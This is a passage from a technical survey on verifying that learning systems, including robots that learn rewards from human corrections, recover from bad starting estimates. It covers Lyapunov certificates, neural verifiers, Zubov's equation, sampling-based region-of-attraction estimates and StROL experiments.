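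The invented learner ė = −e + e³ shows how this works, even with constant bounds instead of linear ones. For V = e², the rate of change is V̇ = −2e² + 2e⁴. On the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the first term is at most −0.02 and the second at most 1.31, so V̇ is at most 1.29. This bound is too loose to show that V falls. On the smaller range from 0.5 to 0.7, the same method bounds V̇ by −0.50 + 0.48 = −0.02, so V falls there. Cutting the full range at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 gives six pieces, and the method proves that V falls on each of them.

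The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving a box along every side produces 4 boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a fast verifier of this type for graphics processors, but acknowledges that the computation it needs grows rapidly with dimension and can eventually make proofs intractable.

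*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough et al., 2026) uses the geometry of ReLU networks. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, so the units divide the region into flat-sided pieces. V is linear on each piece, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is also constant on each piece, so the learning rule is the only nonlinear part of V̇.

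Hyperlyve was tested on networks with 80 units for a system with four variables. One network, with 876,655 pieces, passed in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached no verdict on it within two hours. But the comparison is uneven, because this version of Hyperlyve searched each piece for violations by sampling, which is certain to find them only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

The successor, by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), also called *Hyperlyve*, replaces the sampling with bounds and splitting, so a candidate that passes is proven correct. It also handles networks with several layers and includes the training loop. One example is the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate with eight units divided a square region into 16 pieces. The verifier found violations in ten of them and returned these violations as new training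 points.

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU network of this kind is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but deciding whether one exists is hard in the worst case, as is deciding whether a cubic system is stable. Sum-of-squares certificates are hard to find, but they have the advantage that anyone who has the matrix Q can check it quickly.

### Zubov's equation and the whole region

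A Lyapunov function certifies part of the region of attraction but doesn't show how much it misses. A theorem of Vladimir Zubov describes a function W that captures the whole region. W is zero at the target and between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the region's boundary, and satisfies

∇W·f = −Ψ(1 − W)

where Ψ is positive away from the target. If such a W exists, the region of attraction is exactly the set where W is below 1. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so W does not fall there, and paths on the boundary never get in.

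For the cubic learner, W = e² is a solution. Its rate of change is −2e²(1 − e²), which fits the equation with Ψ = 2e², and it reaches 1 at e = ±1, where the region ends. In general, W is related to how much error builds up on the way to the target. One formula for it is

W = tanh(a ∫ ‖e(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where a and p are positive constants. The integral is finite for starts that recover. For starts that never do, it is infinite and W is 1.

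Reward learners usually move in steps. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an equation for that case by replacing the integral with a sum over steps and making the cost infinite outside a set of permitted states. W is then below 1 only for starts that reach the target without leaving the permitted set. This is the kind of guarantee needed to address Dearnaley's worry about histories that end well but pass through catastrophe, provided that somebody can describe the catastrophic states. The theory assumes that errors near the target shrink exponentially.

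Zubov's equation can rarely be solved exactly, but it is useful as a training signal. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide where to sample. In the paper's cart-and-pole problem, the final region fills less than 1% of the box that contains it, so nearly all random points in the box land outside the region. The method instead draws one batch of points from inside the current estimate of the region and another from where W is close to 1. The box starts small, and the method periodically simulates paths from inside the estimate and widens the box to contain every path that converged.

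Training also needs target values for W, and simulating each path until it converges would be slow. The method instead simulates each path for a short time to compute the first part of the integral, and the network estimates the rest from the state reached. Simulating as little as 0.01 seconds helps. A second stage uses gradient ascent to search for violations and trains the network to remove them. α,β-CROWN then attempts the proof.

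The table compares the average volume of the resulting regions with the best earlier result and gives the time each verifier took on an example.

| System | Variables | Earlier volume | New volume | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
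| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | no answer | 76,443 s |

The proof for the cart took 21 hours, compared with a few seconds for each two-variable system. For a six-variable model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, the new region was about 150,000 times larger than the earlier one, or about seven times wider in each direction (7.3⁶ ≈ 150,000). Li and colleagues searched this region for violations and found none, but did not formally verify it. The earlier methods treat time as a series of steps, so the volumes are not strictly comparable.

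Part of the gain comes from training the controller at the same time as V, so that the true region grows along with the certified one. A designer could try the same with a reward learner by adjusting the learning rule and the certificate together.

Both stages were necessary. On the cart, networks from the first stage alone passed every test with simulated paths, but none passed formal verification. Without the first stage, or with random sampling, no network passed any test. A system can therefore recover from every start tested even when its V does not certify recovery.

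Li and colleagues also found that some of the controllers released by two earlier projects did not hold the system still at its target. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and no proof of convergence to it could be valid. A convergence proof for a misspecified reward learner would fail in the same way if the designer assumed that θ* was an equilibrium when the feedback model had moved the equilibrium elsewhere.

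### Letting V rise for a few steps

A learner's error may have to grow before it shrinks. Suppose the error e has two components, a and b, and each step replaces a with 2b and b with a/8. From a = 0 and b = 1, the squared error ‖e‖² goes from 1 to 4 and then to 1/16. The learner recovers from every start, but ‖e‖² is not a Lyapunov function for it because it can increase.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a condition that allows such detours. V only has to satisfy

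(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x)

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states after x, and the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. In the example, V at most quadruples after one step and is a sixteenth of its starting value after two. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the left-hand side is at most 0.85 times V(x), so the squared error passes the test. The function a² + 16b² would pass the ordinary test, since it falls to a quarter of its value at every step, but somebody would have to find it.

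Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect reward, and usually also produces an estimate of future reward for each state. Long and colleagues use this estimate as a starting point for the Lyapunov function V and train a network to correct it. In a one-variable example, the controller is known to be stable whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. A one-step test built this way succeeds only when γ is above 0.81. A two-step test lowers this threshold to 0.62, and longer tests bring it closer to 1/3.

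Long and colleagues applied the method to trained controllers for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth first. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states. For a cart that swings up a pole, it held at all one million sampled states with M = 20. Neither result is a formal proof, because they say formal verification is still too demanding for existing tools when the weights vary with the state.

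They obtained proofs for simpler controllers that they trained together with V, using fixed weights. Using three steps instead of one enlarged the certified region of a pendulum from 42.9 to 89.6. The gains were only about 10% for a vehicle following a path and for a six-variable quadrotor, and verification took longer because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

Under this condition, a path may leave the certified set before it returns. A reward learner with such a certificate could temporarily hold, and act on, a worse estimate than any of the starting beliefs it was certified to recover from. Long and colleagues also certify how a machine moves after training. Certifying that a learner's beliefs converge would require treating the training process as the system.

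### Proofs that stop short of the target

The worked example of bound propagation began at an error of 0.1 because the method fails on any piece that includes zero. V̇ is zero at the target, so no valid upper bound on V̇ over such a piece can be negative. Splitting the range from 0 to 0.1 in half lets the method verify the outer half but not the inner half, which still includes zero, and the same happens with every further split.

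A trained V often has real violations near the target too. Suppose a network approximates e² well, but its slope is too high by 0.01 everywhere. For the cubic learner, V̇ is (2e + 0.01)(−e + e³), which is positive between e = −0.005 and e = 0. Better training narrows this interval but is unlikely to remove it, because the required decrease shrinks to zero at the target while the network's error does not.

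Many proofs therefore leave out a small ball around the target. According to *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), this is common practice with dReal and unnecessary with Z3. Such a proof shows that the system arrives near the target, but not that it converges to it. Li and colleagues leave out a small level set instead of a ball, and prove that every path from the certified region enters this set and stays there. In the systems they report, the set makes up less than 0.1% of the region's volume. In four dimensions, however, a set with 0.1% of the region's volume can be 18% as wide as the region.

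A reward learner may only need to arrive near the target. If the best option is better than the next by 0.2, estimates that are each off by less than 0.1 still rank it first. But the designer would have to show that the set left out is this small, measured in rewards.

Other methods complete the proof with a separate argument inside the ball. The learning rule is almost linear there, and the eigenvalues of its linear part show whether small errors shrink. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) combined this check with mixed-integer programming. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combined it with dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height in a three-variable system. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses a quadratic Lyapunov function near the target.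 Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose the quadratic part of V so that V is guaranteed to decrease there.

All of these arguments require errors near the target to shrink exponentially. A reward learner's errors may not, because people often don't correct small mistakes. If corrections are proportional to the cube of the error, so that ė = −e³, the linear part is zero and the eigenvalue check is inconclusive. The learner still recovers from every start, but it takes 4,950 units of time to reduce an error from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with 2.3 for ė = −e.

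Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, covers this slower case too. The idea is to build V as

V(e) = A(e)·exp(N(e) − N(0))

where N is the network and A, the anchor, is a fixed function already proved to work close to the target. For the cubic learner, A can be e². The relative rate of change is then

V̇/V = −(2 + e·N′(e))(1 − e²)

At e = 0 this is −2 for any network weights. If |N′| never exceeds 5, the rate is also negative whenever |e| < 0.4, so a verifier only has to check errors with |e| ≥ 0.4. For ė = −e³, dividing once more by e² leaves −(2 + e·N′(e)), and the same reasoning applies.

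The method assumes that one part of the learning rule dominates near the target. The terms of this leading part must all have the same degree, and the leading part must bring the system back to the target by itself. The remainder must shrink faster than the leading part as the error shrinks. A designer must also find and verify an anchor for the leading part and obtain numerical bounds on the remainder and on the network's slope. Under these assumptions, Liu proves that suitable networks can certify sets that come as close as one likes to the full region of attraction. The theorem does not specify how large the networks must be or guarantee that training will find them.

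Liu verified regions for two systems with two variables each. The first describes electrical generators, and the proof took 1,045 seconds with dReal and 20 with α,β-CROWN. The second adds higher-order terms to the cubic system that Liu and Fitzsimmons had proved to have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Its neural certificate took 346 seconds to verify with dReal and 53 with α,β-CROWN.

### How many dimensions proofs have reached

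As of late 2026, formal proofs extend to at least ten variables, but the ten-variable example is unusually easy. Wayment and colleagues used the system ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³, in which no variable affects any other, with V equal to the sum of the absolute values |xᵢ|. A hand calculation shows that V falls, since its rate of change is minus the sum of |xᵢ|³. α,β-CROWN took 740 seconds to prove this outside a small cube around the target. Hyperlyve took 115 seconds with its sampling method.

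The number of pieces in that example doubles with each added variable, from 512 with nine variables to 1,024 with ten. The simple reward learner that Bose and colleagues tested has 30 features, and with 30 variables there would be about a billion pieces. Even if each piece took no longer to check than in the ten-variable case, the whole check would take almost four years on the same hardware.

When the variables interact, verified results cover fewer of them. Long and colleagues certified a region for a six-variable quadrotor in discrete time. For a quadrotor in continuous time, Li and colleagues proved only that paths cannot leave one level set, using a 58-hour check of a thin band around it. More than a million simulated paths converged for their twelve-variable quadrotor, but longer searches often still found points where V did not decrease. Liu tested a ten-variable system with some interactions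 on about a million sampled points and describes the result as numerical evidence, not a certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues report proofs for systems that other current verifiers cannot handle, so the limit may already be somewhat higher.

### What a reward learner would need

To use these methods on a reward learner, a designer has to give the verifier the learning rule. For a small learner, this is the easiest requirement to meet, because the designer wrote the rule and bound propagation handles σ directly.

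The verifier also needs a model of the feedback, with limits on how wrong the model can be. Suppose a learner estimates one reward difference θ, whose true value is θ*, and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. On average,

θ̇ = σ(θ*) − σ(θ)

Let V = (θ − θ*)², with θ between 1 and 1.5 and θ* between 0 and 0.5. For every such pair, the estimate is too high by at least 0.5 and σ(θ) exceeds σ(θ*) by at least 0.109, so V̇ is at most −2 × 0.5 × 0.109, or about −0.109. If people's true choice probabilities differ from the model's by up to 0.05, V̇ is still at most −0.059, but the proof would fail if they differed by 0.12. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* allows the limit on such disturbances to vary with the state, which would suit an assistant that misreads its user less as its estimate improves.

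Finally, the state has to be small enough to search. A robot that learns three feature weights has six state variables once θ* is included, as many as the planar quadrotor. Tracking stored comparisons or the user's trust would add more.

The unknown target also makes the gap near the equilibrium harder to close. In the example above, V̇ is zero along the whole line θ = θ* instead of at a single point. With n features, these points form an n-dimensional surface, and the verifier has to work near every point on it. If each component of θ* lies between −1 and 1, covering the possible targets with boxes of width 0.1 takes 8,000 boxes for three features and about 10 trillion for ten. An anchor that depends only on the error θ − θ* might cover the whole surface with one calculation, but Liu's theorem applies to a single equilibrium at a known location.

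## Estimating a region of attraction from samples

Formal verification of a neural certificate has to cover every point of a region, so the computation required multiplies with each added variable. A tester can instead draw starting points at random, run the learner from each and count how many runs fail to recover. This supports a claim only about most starting points, but the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of variables.

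### Counting failures

If a share ε of all starts fail, the chance that N independent starts all recover is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1% and N = 1,375, this is

0.99¹³⁷⁵ ≈ e^(−13.82) ≈ 0.000000996

A learner that fails from 1% or more of starts therefore has less than one chance in a million of recovering in all 1,375 runs. If every run recovers, the tester can say with 99.9999% confidence that fewer than 1% of starts drawn the same way fail. This confidence describes the test, not the probability that this learner is good.

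In general, bounding the failure rate at ε with confidence 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε runs without a failure. The number of runs grows only slowly as δ shrinks, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε. A bound of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs, and a bound of 0.1% with 99.9999% confidence takes 13,809. A single failure among the 1,375 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.2%.

Physicists and climate scientists use the same count to measure how well power grids and other complex systems withstand shocks. Basin stability, as they call it, is the share of random disturbances from which a system returns to its original state. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) warns that simulations can mislead when paths stay near a boundary for a long time, because a tiny numerical error may carry them into the wrong region.

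### From runs to a region

Cunis (2023), in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*, uses random runs to estimate the boundary of a region of attraction. A failure rate, by contrast, doesn't show which starting beliefs are safe.

The method must determine from a finite run whether a path will converge. Converse theorems show that a convergent system has a Lyapunov function, and one such function is the sum of the squared distances from the target along the whole path. Cunis stops this sum after p steps. Suppose every path that enters a ball of radius r around the target is already proven to converge. If the p + 1 squared distances add up to less than (p + 1)r², at least one of them is below r², so the path has entered the ball. Every start that recovers passes this test for some p, but a start that has not passed by step p may just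 be converging slowly.

The computer then fits a polynomial to the sums from a first batch of starts. Next, it draws fresh starts that do not pass the test and lowers the polynomial's level until the level set excludes all of them. Scenario optimization, the theory of replacing infinitely many requirements with a random sample of them, shows that about 1.58·ln(1/δ)/ε fresh starts are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimated region contains at most a fraction ε of the starts that do not pass. This number does not depend on the number of variables or the polynomial's degree.

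Cunis tested the method on a two-variable machine under each of two controllers, with δ set to one in a million. For the first controller, the method guaranteed an ε of 1.1% from 2,000 fresh starts. In checks on 10,000 points, wrongly included points averaged 0.04% and never exceeded 0.13%. For the second controller, the method guaranteed an ε of 0.73% from 3,000 starts. Raising the polynomial's degree from 2 to 8 for this controller cut the average rate of wrongly excluded points from 11.9% to 1.6%.

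In this guarantee, ε is a share of the failing starts, not of the estimated region. Suppose that 90% of all starts fail and the estimated region holds 9% of all starts. An ε of 1% allows 0.9% of all starts to be in the region by mistake, which is a tenth of the region. With many variables, the true region may fill only a tiny part of the box from which the tester draws, and failing starts in the estimated region could then outnumber the good ones. A tester can guard against this by drawing another 1,375 starts from inside the estimated region and counting the failures.

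### Extrapolating to the worst point

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, March 2026) proposes sampling V̇, the rate of change of a candidate Lyapunov function V, instead of whole runs. The samples come from the region between a small inner level set of V, already certified by other means, and a larger outer one. If the greatest value of V̇ in this region is negative, V decreases everywhere there and the outer set is certified.

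*SCORE* estimates this greatest value of V̇ by running many random searches that climb towards high values, with noise added to each step. It divides the results into blocks and keeps only the highest value from each. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate, and resampling the maxima gives an upper confidence bound on it. *SCORE* accepts the level set if this bound is below zero and the distribution fits the data well enough.

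If V̇ drops near its peak with the p-th power of the distance from it, the share of samples within z of the greatest value is proportional to z^(n/p), where n is the number of variables. The distribution being fitted therefore has shape parameter ξ = −p/n and upper end μ − σ/ξ, where μ and σ are its location and scale. For an ordinary rounded peak, p = 2, so the upper end is σ above μ with two variables and 250σ above μ with 500. In the 500-variable case, misjudging ξ as −0.005 instead of −0.004 would lower the upper end to 200σ above μ. In high dimensions, the bound is therefore a long extrapolation from the observed values.

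The argument also assumes that the searches ran long enough for their results to follow the long-run distribution that the theory describes. Zanotta and colleagues say that finite runs cannot in general establish this, and that a good fit does not prove it. A narrow spike of positive V̇ that no search visited would not show up in the data. They therefore call the result a conditional certificate.

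The second assumption is that V̇ has a single maximum, or a few similar ones, and is not flat nearby. Reward learners easily violate this, because V̇ may stay the same when every reward shifts by the same constant. The designer then has to set that constant before using the method.

On the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator, a sum-of-squares program certified 95% of the true region. *SCORE* certified 83% at 99% confidence using the same polynomial, but only 37% with a simpler candidate of its own. It also accepted a 500-variable system at a nominal confidence of 99.99% within ten minutes, while the sum-of-squares program handled at most 20 variables and the best neural method at most ten. The 500-variable system is linear, though, so solving one set of linear equations would certify it exactly for every start. The test is good evidence that the procedure runs quickly at that size, but it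 gives little reason to trust the bounds for a nonlinear learner.

### Learning a region when the dynamics are unknown

The designer of a reward learner knows the learning rule but not how people will respond, so the average revision at each estimate is unknown. Tacchi and colleagues certify regions for systems with unknown dynamics, using a fixed set of measured states and the rate of change at each. They also need a Lipschitz bound M, which limits how fast the rate of change can vary between states. At a distance d from a measured state, the rate can differ from the measured one by at most Md.

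For the cubic learner ė = −e + e³, M = 2 is a valid bound for errors up to 1 in size. At an error of 0.46, the measured rate is about −0.36, so the rate must be negative within 0.18 of that point for any formula that satisfies this bound. Measurements at 0.19, 0.46 and 0.78 are enough to prove that every error between 0.1 and 0.9 shrinks. If the designer knows only that M is at most 4, the same proof takes six measurements.

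With more variables, the computer divides the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and looks for a V that is linear on each. V must fall for every system that fits the measurements and satisfies the bound M. The search is a convex problem even if the unknown system is highly nonlinear. The guarantee involves no probabilities and covers every start in the certified set, including those an attacker would choose.

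The published examples have only two variables. Tacchi and colleagues used 200 measurements for one system and 400 for another. On a damped pendulum, their method left a diagonal strip uncertified even though the pendulum recovers from every start in it. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) closed this gap by repeating the search on the uncertified part with smaller triangles and new measurements, which took six rounds when the program had no model of the pendulum. *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that chooses where to measure, adding measurements where the existing data don't rule out that the system stands still. This version certified about 50% of the pendulum's region from 147 measurements in 472 seconds, and 46% of a Van der Pol oscillator's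 region from 370 measurements in 937 seconds.

*Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) computes outer estimates, which contain the true region. In a one-variable example, three measurements are enough to prove that no start beyond 0.408 can reach the target set within the time allowed. The true limit is 0.34, so a start at 0.38 lies inside the estimate but does not arrive in time. An outer estimate can therefore rule out recovery but cannot certify it. The paper describes how to compute inner estimates but reports results only for outer ones.

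The number of samples these methods need still grows with dimension, because every point outside the small set already known to be safe must lie close enough to an informative measurement. If each measurement is conclusive for a cube 0.375 wide, covering a box 2 wide takes 6 cubes along each side, or 216 for three variables and about 60 million for ten. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) also found that even spacing tends to require far too many samples, and uses counterexamples to place them unevenly.

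Tacchi and colleagues allow measurement noise only up to a fixed limit, but in human feedback a single choice is far from the average of many. By a standard bound, estimating one average choice probability to within 0.05, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, takes about 2,900 independent answers at a single learner estimate. The user must also supply M, which here limits how quickly people's average response changes as the learner's beliefs change. If M is set too small, the certificate may be false.

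### Starts that an adversary chooses

The 1,375 runs bound the failure rate at 1% for starts drawn the same way as in the test. If the starts in use follow a different distribution, the bound rises to 5%, provided that no set of starts is more than five times as likely as it was in the test. An adversary can choose a failing start every time, or push the learner into one with a burst of bad feedback, so no such limit applies. Certificates against adaptive attackers, such as those of Bose and colleagues, therefore take the worst case over the attacker's choices.

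The failing 1% can also be surprisingly close to the correct values. Suppose that the tester draws starts evenly from a ball of radius 1 around θ*, and that the learner fails whenever its error in one particular direction exceeds d. If 1% of the starts fail, d depends on the number of reward features:

| Features | Distance d to the nearest failing starts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

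A random error is spread over all the features, so it is rarely large in any one direction. With 1,000 features, most random starts are almost 1 away from θ* and recover, but an attacker who pushes in the right direction can prevent recovery by moving the estimate only 0.07. Adding features doesn't change the number of runs needed, but it weakens the protection against an attacker.

*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) measures this distance directly. Its algorithm finds a point on the boundary of the region of attraction and moves along the boundary towards the target until it can get no closer. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the minimal critical shock, which counts only disturbances that have some chance of occurring. A search can find a dangerous direction, but it may stop at a local minimum of the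 distance, so its result is an upper limit on the safe distance. A Lyapunov function gives a lower limit.

Random sampling can in principle find every dangerous area, but it may need a very large number of samples. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, estimating the set of states that a system can reach after a given time so that every point of that set is within a distance r of the estimate. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with both the number of variables and the length of time. If the starting set has the volume of a ball with radius 20r, and the estimate may fail once in a million times, the paper's lower bound is about 6,600 samples for three variables and 66 billion for ten, even over a very short time. In the paper's experiments, choosing samples adversarially reduced the number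 needed, but it still grew with the number of variables.

Researchers who test language models face the same choice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to predict the worst behaviour a model will show over many future queries, assuming that test queries resemble later ones. It notes that a deliberate search for failures may find cases too rare to matter, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made accurate forecasts of this kind by estimating risks on 30% of 7,725 queries and predicting them for the rest. Both papers forecast the behaviour of a finished model, not whether a learner will recover.

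### Recognizing recovery

A run has to stop at some point, and the learner's beliefs may still change afterwards. For example, a test of the assistant that stops asking direct questions could end when the assistant is 99% sure of the truth and count as a recovery, even if the assistant would soon have drifted away from it. Online DPO can lead to the opposite mistake, because it may recover so slowly that the run ends first and counts as a failure.

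Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, measure the share of starts that return within a given time and lengthen the runs until this share levels off. A plateau suggests that the remaining starts will not return, but some may still do so later. When random disturbances never stop, a system that has stayed safe for a long time may still leave the safe region. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that the probability of staying safe forever is zero unless the safe region contains a set that no permitted disturbance can make the system leave.

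Cunis, Zanotta and colleagues, and Tacchi and colleagues all avoid guessing a run's long-term behavior by assuming an already certified small set around the target. For a reward learner, this set surrounds θ*, so the tester needs to know θ* to tell whether a run has entered it. In a simulation, the tester knows θ* because they choose it and generate the feedback from it. Each of the 1,375 runs must then draw a new θ* as well as a new start, and the guarantee covers pairs of starts and simulated people.

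A low failure rate over such pairs can hide a small group of people whose values the learner never learns. If this group is one person in 1,000 and the learner always succeeds for everyone else, there is about a 25% chance that all 1,375 runs succeed. Among a million users, the learner would fail 1,000 people whatever belief it started from. With real users, the tester doesn't know θ* and can only check whether the learner predicts their choices.

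## Experiments in which people correct a robot's reward estimate

Robotics researchers can test recovery with real people by choosing θ* themselves and showing each participant the behaviour to teach. Mehta and colleagues tested StROL this way. StROL is their method for making a robot's learning rule more tolerant of bad corrections, and it appears to be the most direct use so far of Lyapunov analysis on a reward estimate.

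### Which pushes reduce the error

The original learning rule compares x_H, the position the arm reaches under a push, with x_R, the position it would have reached otherwise:

g = ∇θ(R(x_H, θ) − R(x_R, θ))

For a linear reward, g is the change the push makes to the features. If the push moves the cup away from the pitcher, the weight on the distance between them goes up. If it also happens to tilt the cup, the weight on tilt changes too.

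A push helps if it lowers the squared error V. Mehta and colleagues define e as θ* − θ, which reverses the earlier sign, so their condition is

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0

Let s = α‖g‖ be the step length and ψ the angle between the step and the direction from the old estimate to θ*. The condition for the new estimate to be closer to θ* than the old one is then s < 2‖e‖cos ψ. If ‖e‖ = 1 and ψ = 60°, the step must be shorter than 1, and the best length is 0.5, which lowers the error to about 0.87. With the same starting error, a step aimed straight at θ* can be any length below 2. A step with ψ ≥ 90° never reduces the error.

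This ball shrinks as the error does. At an error of 0.1, a step that is 60 degrees off course must be shorter than 0.1 to reduce the error, so someone who keeps pushing with the same force and at the same angle off course will eventually stop helping. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who overcorrects in this way, making the robot alternate between avoiding and approaching the pitcher.

The paper's "basin of attraction" is the set of pushes that meet this condition. To find out which starting estimates recover, one would also have to show that people's actual pushes meet the condition at every later step.

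Even that would not guarantee convergence, although the paper presents the condition as sufficient. Suppose the error starts at 1 and each push points straight at θ*, but the person pushes half as hard each time, so the steps are 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. The error falls at every step but never gets below 0.5. A proof of convergence would also need a minimum decrease for each size of error, and that minimum depends on how long people keep correcting the robot.

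### Training a correction to the learning rule

StROL adds a correction ĝ to the original rule g, so the robot learns by g + ĝ. The correction is a five-layer neural network that takes the robot's position, both actions and the current estimate as inputs. Its output can never be longer than g, so it can cancel a step, double it, or turn it by less than 90 degrees. A step turned by 60 degrees can be no longer than the original. If a push would send the estimate directly away from θ*, the network can at best cancel the step.

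The network learns from simulated teachers before the robot meets anyone:

1. The program draws θ* from a prior, along with a robot position and a current estimate.
2. It finds the push that would bring the estimate closest to θ* under the original rule.
3. It adds random noise to this push, and a consistent bias if the designer expects one.
4. It adds up the changes in V over all the simulated pushes and adjusts the network to make the total as low as possible.

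Training took between 10 and 105 minutes on a computer with eight cores.

The total can be low even when most pushes fail the condition. If one push lowers V by 1 and nine others each raise it by 0.1, the total is −0.1, even though nine of the ten pushes make the estimate worse. The total also does not limit the worst case, and nobody ran a verifier on the trained network.

The total shows that the network is learning to take the step with the lowest average change in V for each push. This step moves the estimate to the average of all the values of θ* that could have produced the push, weighted by their probabilities. An ideal network with no limit on its output would always take it. In one of the paper's examples, θ = −1 means the robot should avoid carrying a cup over a laptop, and θ = +1 means it should go straight to its goal. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, and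 a push is nine times as likely to come from someone who wants the first, the ideal estimate is −0.8. Clumsy pushes do little harm under this rule because similar pushes lead to similar estimates.

But an average of values between −1 and 1 always lies within that range, so nobody could teach this robot a value of −2. Mehta and colleagues warn that a strong correction can trap the learner in this way and stop people from teaching it preferences the designer did not expect. A very weak correction has no effect. The designer has to choose the correction's weight, and Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller weight when the prior or the model of people is unreliable.

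### Earlier ways to handle odd corrections

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the original rule and with two methods that filter people's corrections. The first method comes from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), in which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a person wants to change only one feature with each push. Their robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In a simulation, a noisy teacher who kept pulling the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps under the original rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule.

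In a study with 12 people, the one-feature rule brought the final estimate closer to the correct values when two weights were wrong. When only the weight on the cup's height was wrong, the rule protected the weight on the cup's angle but left the robot further from the correct height.

The one-feature rule can also make a helpful push increase the error. Suppose the first weight is too low by 1, the second is correct, and a push would raise the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.5. Applying both changes lowers the error from 1 to 0.86. The rule keeps only the larger change, which is the accidental one to the second weight, and the error rises to 1.12.

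The second method asks whether the features that the robot knows about can explain a push at all. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, compute the smallest push u* that would have changed the features in the same way as the real push u. The robot's confidence in its interpretation is

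β = k/(2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight that people are assumed to put on effort. If someone pushes straight down and the cup gets closer to the table, u is close to u*, so they probably care about height. If they push mostly sideways, they probably have something else in mind. When the smallest push has length 1, a push of length 2 gives about a fourteenth of the confidence that a push of length 1.1 does. The lower the confidence, the less the robot learns from the push.

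In another 12-person study, this method led to better behaviour than the original rule when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference otherwise. By ignoring a push, the robot avoids making its reward estimate worse, but it keeps the error it already had and still can't learn about the missing feature.

The robot can also be confident in a wrong reward estimate. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a path that kept a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from these the robot inferred that people cared about the laptop. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

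### Results with simulated and real teachers

In the first simulation, a robot car must work out whether the driver behind it wants to overtake or to stay behind until the robot changes lanes. The measure is the final distance between θ and θ*, averaged over 250 simulated drivers. In the second, 100 simulated teachers each correct a robot arm for five timesteps to show whether it should reach for a plate and avoid a cup, or the reverse. The measure is regret, or how much worse the robot's path is than the best path under the teacher's true reward.

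The training noise was 10% of the largest possible action for the car and 25% for the arm, with no bias. VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the paper's code repository, lists the averages. The "network alone" version learns the whole rule from scratch, without g.

| Simulated people | Original rule | One feature | Confidence | Network alone | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, as in training | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
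| Drivers, no noise | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Drivers, 50% noise and bias | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
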